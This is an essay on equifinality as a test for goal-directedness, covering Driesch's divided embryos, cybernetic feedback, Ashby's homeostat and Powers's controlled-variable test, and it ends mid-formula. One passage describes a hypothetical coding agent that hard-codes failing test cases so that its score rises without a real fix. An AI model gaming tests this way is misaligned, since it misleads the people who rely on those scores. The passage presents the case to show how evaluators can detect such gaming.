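# Equifinality as a test for goal-directedness, from embryos to trained policies

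## What the test is and the terms it uses

A system shows equifinality when it reaches the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. Half of a divided sea urchin embryo can still grow into a whole sea urchin, and a homing torpedo can reach the same ship from the south or the west. Since the 1890s, biologists and philosophers have taken equifinality as a sign of goal-directedness, meaning that a system's behaviour is organised towards an end. They disagree about what it takes for behaviour to be organised in this way. They looked for equifinality first in embryos, then in self-steering machines and whole organisms, and researchers now look for it in AI agents that learn by trial and error.

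The test checks whether a system still reaches a supposed end when an investigator starts it somewhere else or knocks it off course partway, without altering the system itself. Over many trials, the results count as evidence that the system is goal-directed if the end stays the same while the starts and routes vary, and as evidence against it if the end shifts with every change.

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), explained the idea with a magnet and a pair of lovers. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings have only one path, and whether they reach the magnet depends on what is in the way. "With the lover it is the end which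 is fixed", James wrote, and the path can change indefinitely. He also compared air bubbles rising through water, which stay trapped under an upturned jar, with a frog, which swims back down and out under the rim.

Romeo and the filings in James's example look alike until an obstacle is put in their way, so watching a system succeed is not enough; somebody has to interfere with it. James also drew a stronger conclusion from the test than most of its users want. He took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the mark of a mind, whereas later writers call torpedoes and bacteria "goal-directed".

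### States, targets and basins

A drop of rain lands in hill country with two lakes, one in the west and one in the east, and runs downhill. The drop's position at a given moment is its state, and the path it takes is its trajectory. Each lake is an attractor, a state or group of states that nearby trajectories enter and do not leave. All the land that drains into the western lake is that lake's basin of attraction. Two drops that land a metre apart on opposite sides of the ridge between the basins end up in different lakes.

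Now suppose someone wants to test whether the drops "seek" the western lake. That lake becomes the target set, the set of states that count as arrival. The attractors belong to the landscape, but the target set is the tester's choice, and the two need not match. Once the tester has chosen, the basin of attraction is simply all the starting states from which the system arrives in the target set. (Nobody thinks that rain has goals, or that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has one, and any serious version of the test needs a way to keep such cases out.)

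The choice of target set can decide the result. The marine biologist E. S. Russell describes T. H. Morgan's experiments on flatworms in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), a chapter first published in 1945. Morgan halved flatworms that had shrunk through long starvation, and each half still grew into a complete but tiny worm. Both halves reach the target set if it is "a complete worm", but neither does if it is "a complete worm of normal size".

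A state can be something other than a location. The state of a house with a thermostat is its temperature, as Lee and McShea (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, and a person working on a problem in her head moves through the states of the problem. Most systems of interest never settle into equilibrium, so *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) treats the goal as a direction that a system keeps to under a variety of circumstances, rather than as a final resting state.

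Lancaster University's glossary entry *Equifinality* describes the pattern mathematically as a many-to-one mapping from initial states to a single final state. That description is useful, but the entry also makes such mappings the defining mark of non-linear systems. This is too strong, because a damped spring that follows a linear equation also settles at the same length from any initial stretch.

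### Agents, policies and rewards

The AI agents discussed here mostly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, an agent receives some information about its situation and picks an action. For example, a simulated cleaning robot may have to get back to its charging dock. Its state is its position and heading in the flat, and its actions are moves and turns. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, usually a trained neural network.

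Reward is a number that the training program assigns after each action, say 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run, which starts when the program puts the robot down and ends when the robot docks or runs out of time. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After training, the policy normally picks actions without receiving any reward, and researchers test this finished policy. The reward shows what the trainers encouraged, but the policy's behaviour may have a different end or none at all.

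Engineers also distinguish closed-loop systems, which adjust their actions to what they sense, from open-loop systems, which run a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. A robot that only plays back "four steps forward, turn left, two steps forward" reaches its dock from one spot in the hall but hits a wall if it starts in the bathroom.

### Plasticity, persistence and what the tester can change

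Philosophers usually split the behaviour the test looks for into two properties. Plasticity is reaching the end from many starting points or by many routes. Persistence is returning to a course towards the end after being pushed off it. Lee and McShea illustrate both with a torpedo, a bacterium and a student. The torpedo finds the ship from different launch points (plasticity) and returns to its course after the noise of passing whales draws it aside (persistence). The bacterium reaches a piece of sugar from the edge of the dish or from near the middle, even though small currents keep deflecting it. The student gets to her lecture from the dining hall or from her dorm, even if she stops on the way to say hello to a friend.

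The terms are easy to misread because neighbouring fields use the same words for other things. In the study of random walks, persistence means keeping the same heading from one step to the next. A bacterium that swims steadily away from sugar is highly persistent in that sense, but not at all in the sense that matters for goals.

Plasticity and persistence are also less distinct than they look. After the whales have lured the torpedo away, it has to find the ship from a new position, which is the same task a torpedo launched from that position would face. Lee and McShea accept that, in principle, persistence is just the tendency to move towards the goal from any arbitrary point. The two differ more clearly in a system with a memory, because a system that has been disturbed carries a history that a fresh one lacks.

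A tester can apply three kinds of perturbation. A start perturbation changes the state in which the system begins, for example by putting the robot down in the bathroom instead of the hall. A mid-course perturbation displaces the system or overrides its action while it is under way, such as by picking the robot up and turning it round, or forcing a left turn when the policy picked a right. A target perturbation moves, removes or replaces the supposed goal without changing the system, for example by carrying the dock into another room. Start perturbations mostly test plasticity, and mid-course perturbations mostly test persistence. Target perturbations help to establish what the goal is.

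Biologists can do this last kind of experiment too. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's argument that experiments with artificial lights can show the goal of this movement to be a roughly constant level of light. The movement's goal is distinct from its function, which is the useful effect that explains why a trait is there. Wright thought the function was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. Traits of any sort can have a function, but only activities, behaviours and processes can have a goal. In Okasha's example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

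A mid-course perturbation can also push a system into its target set. Russell reports that a beetle on its back stops struggling if someone gives it an object to cling to. Similarly, when a rabbit loses blood, its bone marrow makes extra red cells until the count returns to normal, but this extra production never begins if the experimenter quickly replaces the lost blood by transfusion.

Russell listed five marks of goal-directed activity. First, action stops when the system reaches the goal. Second, action usually continues if the system does not reach the goal. Third, the action may change, with one method replacing or making up for another. Fourth, the system reaches the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, which is equifinality. Fifth, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. Russell's list is broader than the test, since a system could reach the same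 end from every starting point without switching between methods as he describes.

The rule about leaving the system unaltered is hard to keep, and many of the classic experiments seem to break it. James reports that a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and that if this foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Russell describes a dung beetle that goes on rolling its ball after losing both hind legs, and keeps trying with the end of its abdomen after losing the middle pair too. Whether these injuries change the system or only its state depends on where the tester draws the boundary. If the system is the whole animal, the experimenter has altered it, but if the system is the animal's nervous system, the missing legs are part of the situation it has to deal with, and the operation is a drastic start perturbation. The second reading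 makes better sense of the experiments, including their failures. A dung beetle that loses only its front legs is helpless, which means that its basin of attraction has an edge.

### Two meanings of "equifinality"

In this test, equifinality means that a single system reaches the same end from many different starts. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who made the word widely known, defined it in *General System Theory* (1968) as reaching the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. *Equifinality*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web's online dictionary of cybernetics, gives two definitions. The first is that different initial conditions lead to similar effects, and the second is that behaviour is "oriented towards" certain final states wherever it started. A test for goal-directedness needs the first definition, because the second already assumes that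 the behaviour is goal-directed.

The other sense of equifinality concerns many systems that reach the same outcome through different mechanisms or strategies. Someone who sees only the outcome therefore cannot infer which mechanism or strategy produced it.

In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), the embryologist Hans Driesch used the word "equifinality" for individuals of the same species reaching the same end from the same starting point by different routes. His example was the polyp *Tubularia*, which regrows a lost head by first laying down two rings of tentacle rudiments. When Driesch removed one of the rings at an early stage, some polyps finished the head with the ring they had and added the missing part later. Some dissolved the remaining ring and began again, and others made two rings out of the one. Driesch did not believe that identical conditions could lead to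 different routes, so he assumed hidden differences in something like age or metabolism.

*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) uses the many-mechanisms sense. It opens with two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. It then describes two coding agents, built on language models, that are asked to fix a bug. An agent scores 1 if its modified code passes all the tests provided and 0 if it does not. Agent A hard-codes the specific failing cases so that those tests pass, while Agent B identifies the class of bug and repairs the underlying algorithm. Both score 1. This is a stylised scenario and not an experiment, but it is enough to show that different mechanisms can produce the same score.

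The paper also states that point formally. M(π) is the score of a policy π, and φ(π) is some property that the score does not directly show, such as robustness or the strategy in use. If two policies have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then M does not identify φ, meaning the score alone cannot determine φ. The evaluator needs a further measurement B, taken from the agent's trajectories, that differs whenever φ differs. For the coding agents, Cherep and colleagues suggest looking at the size of the edit, the complexity of its control structure and its level of abstraction.

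Their customer service example comes closer to a perturbation test. One agent asks questions and works towards a solution, while another offers a refund straight away, and both customers click "satisfied". They propose varying the difficulty of the complaint and checking whether the length of the conversation changes with it. An agent that behaves the same way for every complaint is probably following a script.

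Researchers have found cases of the same thing in simulated walking. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raffin and colleagues that compared policies trained by reinforcement learning with a simple open-loop oscillator, which moves the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignores the sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the trained policies got much worse, while the oscillator kept going.

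Both senses can apply to a single agent. A cleaning robot may reach its dock from every room in the flat, which is equifinality in the first sense. It may do so by planning over a map, following the walls until the dock comes into view, or looking up a stored move for each square of the floor.

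## Driesch's divided embryos and what he inferred from them

In the 1880s many embryologists believed that an egg contains a complicated hidden structure whose parts correspond to the parts of the adult. August Weismann placed this structure in the nucleus. On his theory, each division of the egg divides the structure among the daughter cells, perhaps separating right from left first and upper from lower later, until every cell holds only the piece that determines its own fate. Development of this kind could not be equifinal, because a cell that has received only the instructions for the left half of an animal can only make a left half.

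The anatomist Wilhelm Roux held much the same view, and in 1888 he tested it on frog eggs. He had already noticed that the first furrow across a frog's egg tends to lie along the future midline of the body. It did so in 80 per cent of cases, according to J. W. Jenkinson's textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909), although the number of eggs was small. After an egg had divided into two cells, Roux pushed a hot needle into one of them. The other cell went on dividing and grew into half an embryo, with only one side of the body.

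### Shaking sea urchins apart

Hans Driesch set out to repeat this result on a hardier animal. In Trieste in the spring of 1891, he tried to separate the first two cells of sea urchin embryos instead of killing one of them. He describes in *Entwicklungsmechanische Studien* how he put 50 to 100 eggs in a tube four centimetres long with a little seawater and shook it as hard as he could for five minutes or more. A good batch gave him only about ten isolated cells. Roughly half of the cells he isolated were dead, but he eventually had around 50 that could develop.

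At first the isolated cells developed as Roux would have predicted. A normal sea urchin embryo of 16 cells has four very small cells at one pole. Most of the isolated cells produced exactly half of this pattern, eight cells with two small ones among them, and by evening they had formed open hemispheres. Driesch found the idea of a free-swimming half-embryo odd and assumed that the half-embryos would die. The next morning he found small, complete spheres swimming in his dishes.

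Of the 50 or so cells, 30 became blastulae, which are hollow balls of cells. The others died earlier, or Driesch killed them to examine them under the microscope. Fifteen of the 30 reached the gastrula stage, when the gut folds inwards. Nine reached the prism-shaped stage that follows, and three became plutei, the swimming larvae of sea urchins. These three were normal except for their size.

Driesch got three larvae from 50 cells, a much weaker result than some retellings suggest. Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, says that every cell that survived the first divisions became a pluteus. But Driesch also kept embryos that he had shaken without separating their cells, and at least half of these turned cloudy and died as blastulae or gastrulae too. The losses therefore probably came from the rough treatment and the tiny dishes rather than from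 the missing half. The form of the survivors also matters, because Roux's theory predicted half-gastrulae with half a gut, and none of the 15 gastrulae was like that.

In another 41 eggs, the shaking had only stretched the two cells apart inside their membrane. Seventeen of these looked clearly divided by the end of the first day, and their development showed that the same material could make one animal or two. Ten still developed into single animals, though misshapen ones, six split into separate twins, and one became conjoined twins.

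Driesch later showed that one cell from a four-cell embryo can also make a whole larva, and so can three of the four together. He had not checked whether each of the four cells from the same embryo can do it, so one of them might still have been special. Theodor Boveri tested this in 1902. He used Curt Herbst's discovery that the cells of a sea urchin embryo separate by themselves in seawater without calcium, which is much gentler than shaking. Boveri raised the four cells of single embryos separately, and each cell developed into a pluteus.

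Driesch also rearranged embryos without removing anything. The third division of a sea urchin egg is normally horizontal and leaves four cells stacked on four. Driesch pressed eggs between two glass plates, which made each form a flat sheet of eight cells instead. When he released the pressure, the next division produced two sheets of eight, one above the other. The nuclei now had different neighbours from those in a normal embryo, but the larvae were normal. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* explains that they should have been deformed if Weismann and Roux were right that different nuclei carry different instructions.

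*The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, from a later revision of Driesch's lectures, adds two more cases. Driesch fused two sea urchin embryos at the blastula stage and raised a single giant animal from them. Hans Spemann tied a hair round a newt's egg to confine the nucleus to one side. A nucleus crossed to the other side only after divisions had produced 8 or 16 nuclei. On Weismann's theory, that nucleus carried only an eighth or a sixteenth of the instructions, but both sides grew into complete animals.

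Roux's half-frog still needed an explanation. T. H. Morgan repeated the needle experiment in 1895 and found that the surviving cell made a half-embryo if he left the egg alone, but could make a whole one if he turned the egg over, which let its contents shift. Kearl reports that Jesse McClendon reproduced Driesch's result in frogs in 1910. Roux's surviving cell could have made a whole frog, but the dead cell attached to it prevented this.

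### Fate as a function of position

To describe these results, Driesch distinguished the prospective value of a part of an embryo, which is what it actually becomes, from its prospective potency, which is everything it could become. In a sea urchin blastula of about a thousand cells, a part's potency is much wider than its value. When Driesch cut the blastula in half, both halves could form whole larvae wherever he made the cut, as long as it ran along or near the axis from pole to pole.

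Driesch called a tissue an equipotential system if all its parts have the same potency. The system is *harmonious* if the parts that remain, whichever they are, each form a different portion of one well-proportioned whole. The sea squirt *Clavellina* was an extreme example. Its gill basket, once cut off, could lose nearly all its structure and shrink to a small white ball. After a rest, the ball turned into a tiny but complete sea squirt. Driesch could even cut the basket in two first, in any direction, and the pieces that survived did the same.

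In his Gifford Lectures of 1907 and 1908 he put the idea into a formula:

p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E)

The prospective value of an element X depends on s, the absolute size of the piece containing X; on l, the position of the cut edge relative to fixed lines in the original embryo; and on E, which is the same in every case and contains the normal proportions of the animal.

Suppose, for example, that the first third of any row of cells becomes head, the second third trunk and the last third tail. In an intact row of 12, cell 5 becomes trunk. If someone removes cells 7 to 12, cell 5 is the fifth of six and becomes tail. If someone instead removes cells 1 to 4 and also 11 and 12, cell 5 is the first of six and becomes head. Both pieces have size s = 6, but l, the number of cells missing from the front, is 0 in the first piece and 4 in the second. If x is a cell's original number, its fate depends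 on the fraction (x − l)/s, and E is the rule that turns this fraction into head, trunk or tail.

This is a very good description, and it states equifinality more exactly than most later ones because it specifies what varies and what stays constant. But it doesn't explain E, which is the whole puzzle, since something has to specify the proportions and apply them to whatever piece is left.

### The argument to entelechy

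Driesch thought he could prove that E was nothing physical. By a machine he meant any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific effect, so his argument was aimed at far more than cogs and levers. It runs as follows:

1. If physics and chemistry alone explain how an embryo takes shape, then the embryo contains a machine, and a machine that builds a specific three-dimensional body must itself have a specific three-dimensional structure.
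2. Any piece of the embryo above a certain size can develop into a whole animal, so every such piece must contain the complete machine.
3. These pieces overlap in countless ways, so any given bit of the embryo would have to be one part of the first machine, a different part of the second, and so on without end.
4. No machine is like that, because a machine "cannot remain itself" if someone takes parts away or rearranges them at will.
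5. Therefore the embryo contains no such machine, and physics and chemistry alone do not explain its development.

Driesch had also ruled out signals from outside the embryo, because they could not distinguish one cell of a uniform tissue from the next. He concluded that E was a basic factor in nature, found only in living things. He named it *entelechy*, a word from Aristotle that he explained as something that bears its end in itself. Entelechy has complexity but no parts in space, so a knife cannot divide it, which was supposed to exempt it from the fourth premise.

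*Hans Driesch and Vitalism* (Innes, 1987) argues that vitalism, the view that life involves something beyond physics and chemistry, shaped Driesch's choice of experiments from early on, and that he did not convert to it suddenly or because he had run out of ideas. The 1891 paper supports this only in part. Its introduction already contains the phrase "unmetaphysical vitalism", but there Driesch also expects his findings to fit into a mechanistic picture of the world. *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* describes a theory he held after 1891 but before he introduced entelechy, in which differences in the egg's protoplasm trigger each step of development.

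### The premise that failed

Driesch admitted that his proof worked by exclusion, so it holds only if he ruled out every alternative. The list of alternatives in his fourth premise was incomplete. A bar magnet is a small counterexample, because each half of a broken magnet has a north and a south pole. Driesch knew this, since he used magnets as his model of how an egg keeps its polarity. *Experimental Embryology* describes his picture of an egg made of similar particles, all polarised in the same way as the egg itself, so that only a piece's size limits what it can do. But he thought such an arrangement could supply only the main axes, and that the detailed form needed something else.

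Driesch's larger mistake was to assume that cutting an embryo in half cuts its instructions in half. A cell copies its chromosomes before it divides and passes on a full set, so half an embryo has half as many copies of the instructions, but each copy is complete. Genetically, an early embryo is roughly the kind of machine Driesch made fun of, one "which is the same in all its parts".

Some of the evidence was in print before Driesch gave his lectures. In the same 1902 paper, Boveri studied sea urchin eggs that two sperm had fertilised. A normal cell of the species he used has about 36 chromosomes. A doubly fertilised egg starts with 54, copies them to make 108, and then splits into four cells at once. Each cell receives a random mixture of chromosomes, 27 on average. Boveri separated these cells as he had separated the normal ones. Only about one in eight reached the gastrula stage, hardly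 any became plutei, and sister cells usually developed differently.

A shortage of chromosomes could not be the reason, because egg fragments that contained only the 18 chromosomes of a single sperm had grown into normal larvae. Boveri concluded that different chromosomes do different things and that a cell needs the right combination of them. So every cell contained a material arrangement that did not remain itself when parts went missing, and Driesch's cuts had left that arrangement intact.

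Full copies in every cell explain why a half-embryo can make a whole, but not how identical cells come to do different things in the right places. Driesch came close to an answer. He imagined a substance that partly breaks down into two others, which collect at opposite poles, so that the embryo has three zones. Removing half of the embryo also removes half of each substance, so the zones keep their proportions. He rejected the idea because an animal has far more parts than kinds of material, and because the bones of a foot all have different shapes although they are made of the same material.

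Biologists can now answer that objection. Cells can respond differently to different amounts of one substance, so a signal that is strong at one end of a tissue and weak at the other can mark out several regions. Cells also combine many such signals. In the 1960s Lewis Wolpert compared the problem to a French flag, which must be one third blue, one third white and one third red, whatever its length.

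A simple gradient does not solve the flag problem, though. Suppose a signal spreads from one end of the tissue and decays, so that its concentration at distance x is C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ), where C₀ is the concentration at the source and λ is the distance over which it falls by a factor of about 2.7. If cells are blue only where the concentration is above a threshold T, the blue region ends at x = λ ln(C₀/T), regardless of the tissue's length. Half a flag would have a full-sized blue stripe and little or no red. For a smaller flag to keep the right proportions, λ has to shrink along with the tissue.

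In 2013 Hidehiko Inomata and colleagues described how the back half of an early frog embryo can still form a small, well-proportioned tadpole after an experimenter cuts away the belly half. The back side releases a protein called Chordin, which blocks the signals that turn tissue into belly. Enzymes break Chordin down, and the faster they do so, the shorter the distance it travels. In the simplest model, that distance is the square root of the ratio of its diffusion rate to its breakdown rate. A second protein, Sizzled, protects Chordin from these enzymes. Sizzled comes from the belly side, lasts a long time and spreads widely.

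When an embryo loses its belly half, it loses its main source of Sizzled. Its Chordin then breaks down quickly and no longer reaches the far end, where belly signals rise and cells begin to make Sizzled again. As Sizzled builds up, Chordin lasts longer and spreads further, until it starts to suppress the belly signals and, with them, the production of more Sizzled. Chordin's range eventually settles at one that suits the smaller embryo. This interaction between two proteins and some enzymes is how s enters the function f in Driesch's formula.

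Cells can also create a pattern where there was hardly any. On the future mouth side of a sea urchin embryo, cells make a protein called Nodal. Nodal increases its own production and that of Lefty, an inhibitor that spreads further. A slight initial difference between the sides grows until one side has all the Nodal and the rest of the embryo has none. Half an embryo can repeat this process from whatever small differences remain.

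None of this undermines the experiments, and Driesch was right about what they refuted. An embryo that makes a whole from a half is not following Weismann's plan, in which each cell has only its own piece of the instructions. But equifinality ruled out only that mechanism and left many others possible, including some nobody had yet thought of. Von Bertalanffy later made a more general reply to vitalism, based on systems that exchange matter with their surroundings. The failure of the argument for entelechy also does not settle whether development is goal-directed. On a popular account of biological goals, living things act to maintain their own organisation. Rama points out in *Autonomy and Development* that this account does not fit embryos well, because an embryo is changing towards an organisation it has never had.

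### Where the embryo stops recovering

The first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from pole to pole, so each of the first four cells gets some upper and some lower material. The third division is horizontal and separates the upper material from the lower. In 1891 Driesch had already guessed that, if a whole larva needs material from every level, the four-cell stage might be the last at which a single cell can make one.

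His later results supported the same conclusion. When he cut a blastula near the equator instead of along the axis, the upper half usually never developed past the blastula stage. When he cut an embryo horizontally at the start of gut formation, the lower part became a complete larva, but the upper part formed only the organs that come from the outer layer. Driesch therefore limited his claim to cells arranged *around* the axis. The restriction does not defeat his argument, because there are still endless ways to cut an embryo lengthwise. But he wrote in the caption to his diagram of the argument that the machine would have to be complete in "every imaginable volume, no matter of what size", which goes well beyond what he had found.

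The Swedish zoologist Sven Hörstadius worked out the pattern in the 1920s and 1930s by cutting embryos with fine glass needles. Halves from a lengthwise cut grew into small normal larvae, as Driesch had said. After a cut along the equator, the upper half developed no further than a hollow ball covered in long cilia, with no gut or skeleton. The lower half usually grew a gut far too large for its body. These upper and lower halves had the full set of genes and were the same size as the lengthwise halves, so the direction of the cut explained the different outcomes.

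The direction of the cut matters because the egg's materials differ from top to bottom before it divides, and cells at the lower pole use them to start the chain of signals that leads to a gut. A lengthwise cut leaves some of these cells in each half, but a cut along the equator leaves the upper half with none. When Hörstadius added the four smallest cells from the lower pole of a 16-cell embryo to an isolated upper half, the two together developed into a complete larva.

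Chemical treatment can change how even an uncut embryo develops. Herbst found that lithium salts make sea urchin embryos form a much enlarged gut on the outside of the body, with no skeleton. These larvae do not look sick, and they resemble one another, so the treated embryos also converge, but on a different end state. He also raised embryos in water without sulphate, where they failed to develop a left and a right side. After about a day, some kept their radial symmetry even after he returned them to ordinary seawater.

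Other species have narrower limits. Single cells from a two-cell comb jelly embryo grow into half-animals, much like Roux's frog. Henry Crampton removed a lobe of protoplasm from a mollusc embryo at the two-cell stage, and the resulting larva lacked the tissue that normally forms between skin and gut but was otherwise complete. A researcher who had started with molluscs might have concluded that embryos are mosaics and stopped testing.

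Equifinality always holds over some range of perturbations, so the claim that sea urchin embryos reach the same end from different starts is incomplete until the starts are specified. In the same embryos at the same age, a test that used only lengthwise cuts would show nothing but recovery, while one that used only horizontal cuts would show mostly failure. Driesch recognised that he was generalising when he said that an untouched embryo has the potency to make two larvae. He told his audience that this assumes it would have behaved like the ones he had divided. That is a fair assumption about another embryo of the same species cut in the same way, but Hörstadius's upper halves show that it is unreliable when the cut is different.

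## Cybernetics: negative feedback as the mechanism of purpose

Driesch thought no machine could do what a divided embryo does. By the 1940s, engineers were building machines, such as the homing torpedo, that had a more modest kind of equifinality, and they knew which parts produced it.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took such machines as a model for purpose in general. Their short essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

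The essay describes any object, living or not, only by its inputs and outputs. It sorts behaviour by four questions, and each question after the first applies only if the previous answer was yes.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its behaviour? | Active | Passive, like a thrown object or a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, like a roulette wheel |
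| Do signals from the goal guide the behaviour while it is under way? | Teleological, like a homing torpedo | Non-teleological, like a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat that runs to where a mouse is heading | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

On this account, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock has no goal because its movement does not lead to any final condition, even though its owner uses it for a purpose. A gun has none either, since someone can just as well fire it at random.

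Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the difference between the object's present state and its final state steers what it does next. They thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects. Feedback requires no such causes, because the error comes before the correction.

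The snake's strike is probably too fast for its eyes to correct, but the snake can aim from many positions, so it would do well on a test that varied only its starting position. It would miss if the frog jumped after the strike had begun. Varying only the starting position therefore cannot distinguish a closed-loop system from one that aims once and then runs open-loop.

### How a loop corrects an error

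Suppose a torpedo is pointing 40 degrees to the right of a ship. Once a second, its steering mechanism does two things:

1. It measures the angle between its heading and the direction of the ship's noise. This angle is the error.
2. It turns the torpedo back towards the noise by half of that angle.

The error falls from 40 degrees to 20, then to 10, 5 and 2.5. If a wave now knocks the torpedo back to an error of 20 degrees, the next errors are again 10, 5 and 2.5. The mechanism needs no record of the wave, because it responds only to the current error.

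If k is the fraction of the error that each turn removes, then each error is (1 − k) times the last one, and after n turns

eₙ = (1 − k)ⁿ e₀

With k = 0.5, the error shrinks towards zero whatever its initial value e₀, so the system shows equifinality. If the mechanism turned the torpedo the wrong way, the feedback would be positive, and the error would grow from 40 to 60 to 90.

Correcting too strongly also causes trouble. With k = 1.5, the torpedo overshoots, but its errors still shrink: 40, −20, 10, −5. With k = 2.5, the errors grow: 40, −60, 90, −135. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

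A constant push can leave a constant error even in a stable loop. If a current turns the torpedo 5 degrees off course between corrections, the mechanism with k = 0.5 settles at a measured error of 10 degrees, because each 5-degree correction then cancels the current's effect. A tester who counted only a perfect heading as success would conclude that this torpedo had no goal, so the target set needs some tolerance.

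### Ashby's homeostat

The torpedo's feedback loop works only if somebody wires it correctly. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how an animal gets its own wiring right, as a kitten does when it learns to behave near a fire. In the late 1940s he built a machine, the homeostat, to show that a simple mechanism could do this.

The homeostat had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three, which pushed on their magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of these connections, the magnets either settled in the centre or swung away from it. Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, and each position set different connection values, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees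 from the centre, its switch began to step from one position to the next, and it stopped only when the magnet came back.

In the simplest demonstration, a single unit fed its output back into itself. The operator pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre, as it would in any stable system. The operator then reversed the connection, so the unit drove its magnet away from the centre. When the magnet passed the limit, the switch moved on one step, and the new value happened to make the unit stable again. After a second reversal, three new values failed before the fourth worked. After each recovery, another push confirmed that the magnet returned to the centre.

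Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of when the machine was built. In one test, the operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable and ran through new settings until it reached settings that made it stable again. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings kept it stable only with the fibre in place.

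Ashby called a system like this *ultrastable*. An ordinary feedback loop brings the magnets back to the centre, and a slower process changes that loop whenever it fails badly enough. He illustrated the difference with an automatic pilot whose connections to the wing flaps are reversed. An ordinary one would respond to a small roll by rolling the plane further until it crashed. An ultrastable one would do the same only until the roll became large enough to trigger a change in its wiring.

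Ashby counted this as adaptation because he thought an animal is adapted when it and its surroundings form a stable system, in which the quantities its survival depends on stay within safe limits. He applied the idea to an experiment in which the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put rats on an electrified grid. A rat would jump, squeal and bite the grid until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. In Ashby's terms, the shocks keep changing the rat's wiring until the rat behaves in a way that stops them.

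The homeostat passes a harder test than the torpedo does. Reversing a connection changes the system itself, which a tester normally avoids, and the magnets still end up in the centre. But the machine's search is blind, since the way in which one setting fails has no influence on which setting comes next. (Ashby later proved, with Roger Conant, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but he needed no such model to explain the homeostat.)

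### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Nobody needs an experiment to find out what a homeostat regulates, because its builder can look at the wiring diagram. With a person or an animal, the tester has to work it out from behaviour. William T. Powers, a control engineer who had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, as The Psychologist recounts, proposed a way to do this. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, reprints the 1973 article in which he described it. With a final check that he added later, the test for the controlled variable goes as follows:

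1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance that should affect this variable, and calculate how much the variable would change if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the actual change.
4. If the change is about as large as the calculation predicted, reject the guess and try another. If it is much smaller, look for the action that is cancelling the disturbance.
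5. Check that the system can sense the variable. If the tester blocks its view of the variable, control should stop.

Powers gives the example of testing whether a soldier standing to attention is controlling the angle of one arm. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees, but it moves the soldier's arm only one degree, which is consistent with the soldier controlling the angle.

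Because of the calculation in step 2, staying put is not enough to pass the test. A statue's arm would stay put, but the statue fails because nobody would have predicted that its arm would move. Comparing the prediction with what happens also offers a way to deal with a marble in a bowl, whose return to the bottom follows from the bowl's shape.

The soldier then receives an order to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists short pushes, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways as the helicopter approaches. The angle between the arm and the soldier's line of sight now stays near zero. Powers concluded that the soldier has two control systems, and that the pointing system works by changing the angle that the other system maintains. A tester who watched for half a second and another who watched for ten seconds would correctly identify different goals.

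*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) reports a series of tracking experiments. In the simplest, a practised subject used a handle to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen. A computer added a slowly varying random number to the handle's position, and the sum set the bar's position. The subject could see the bar but not the random number. In runs of about a minute, the bar typically strayed from the dots by about 2 per cent of the full scale, because the handle's movements almost cancelled the changes in the random number.

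The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99, although the subject could sense the disturbance only through the bar. The correlation between the handle and the bar was usually below 0.1, because a well-controlled variable hardly moves, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. An experimenter looking for whatever correlated best with the subject's behaviour would have dismissed the bar, the one thing the subject was controlling.

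Powers then put four bars on the screen, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four, but it pushed the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. He asked subjects to choose one bar and hold it steady, and used the test to find out which one they had chosen. For each bar he calculated a stability factor,

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

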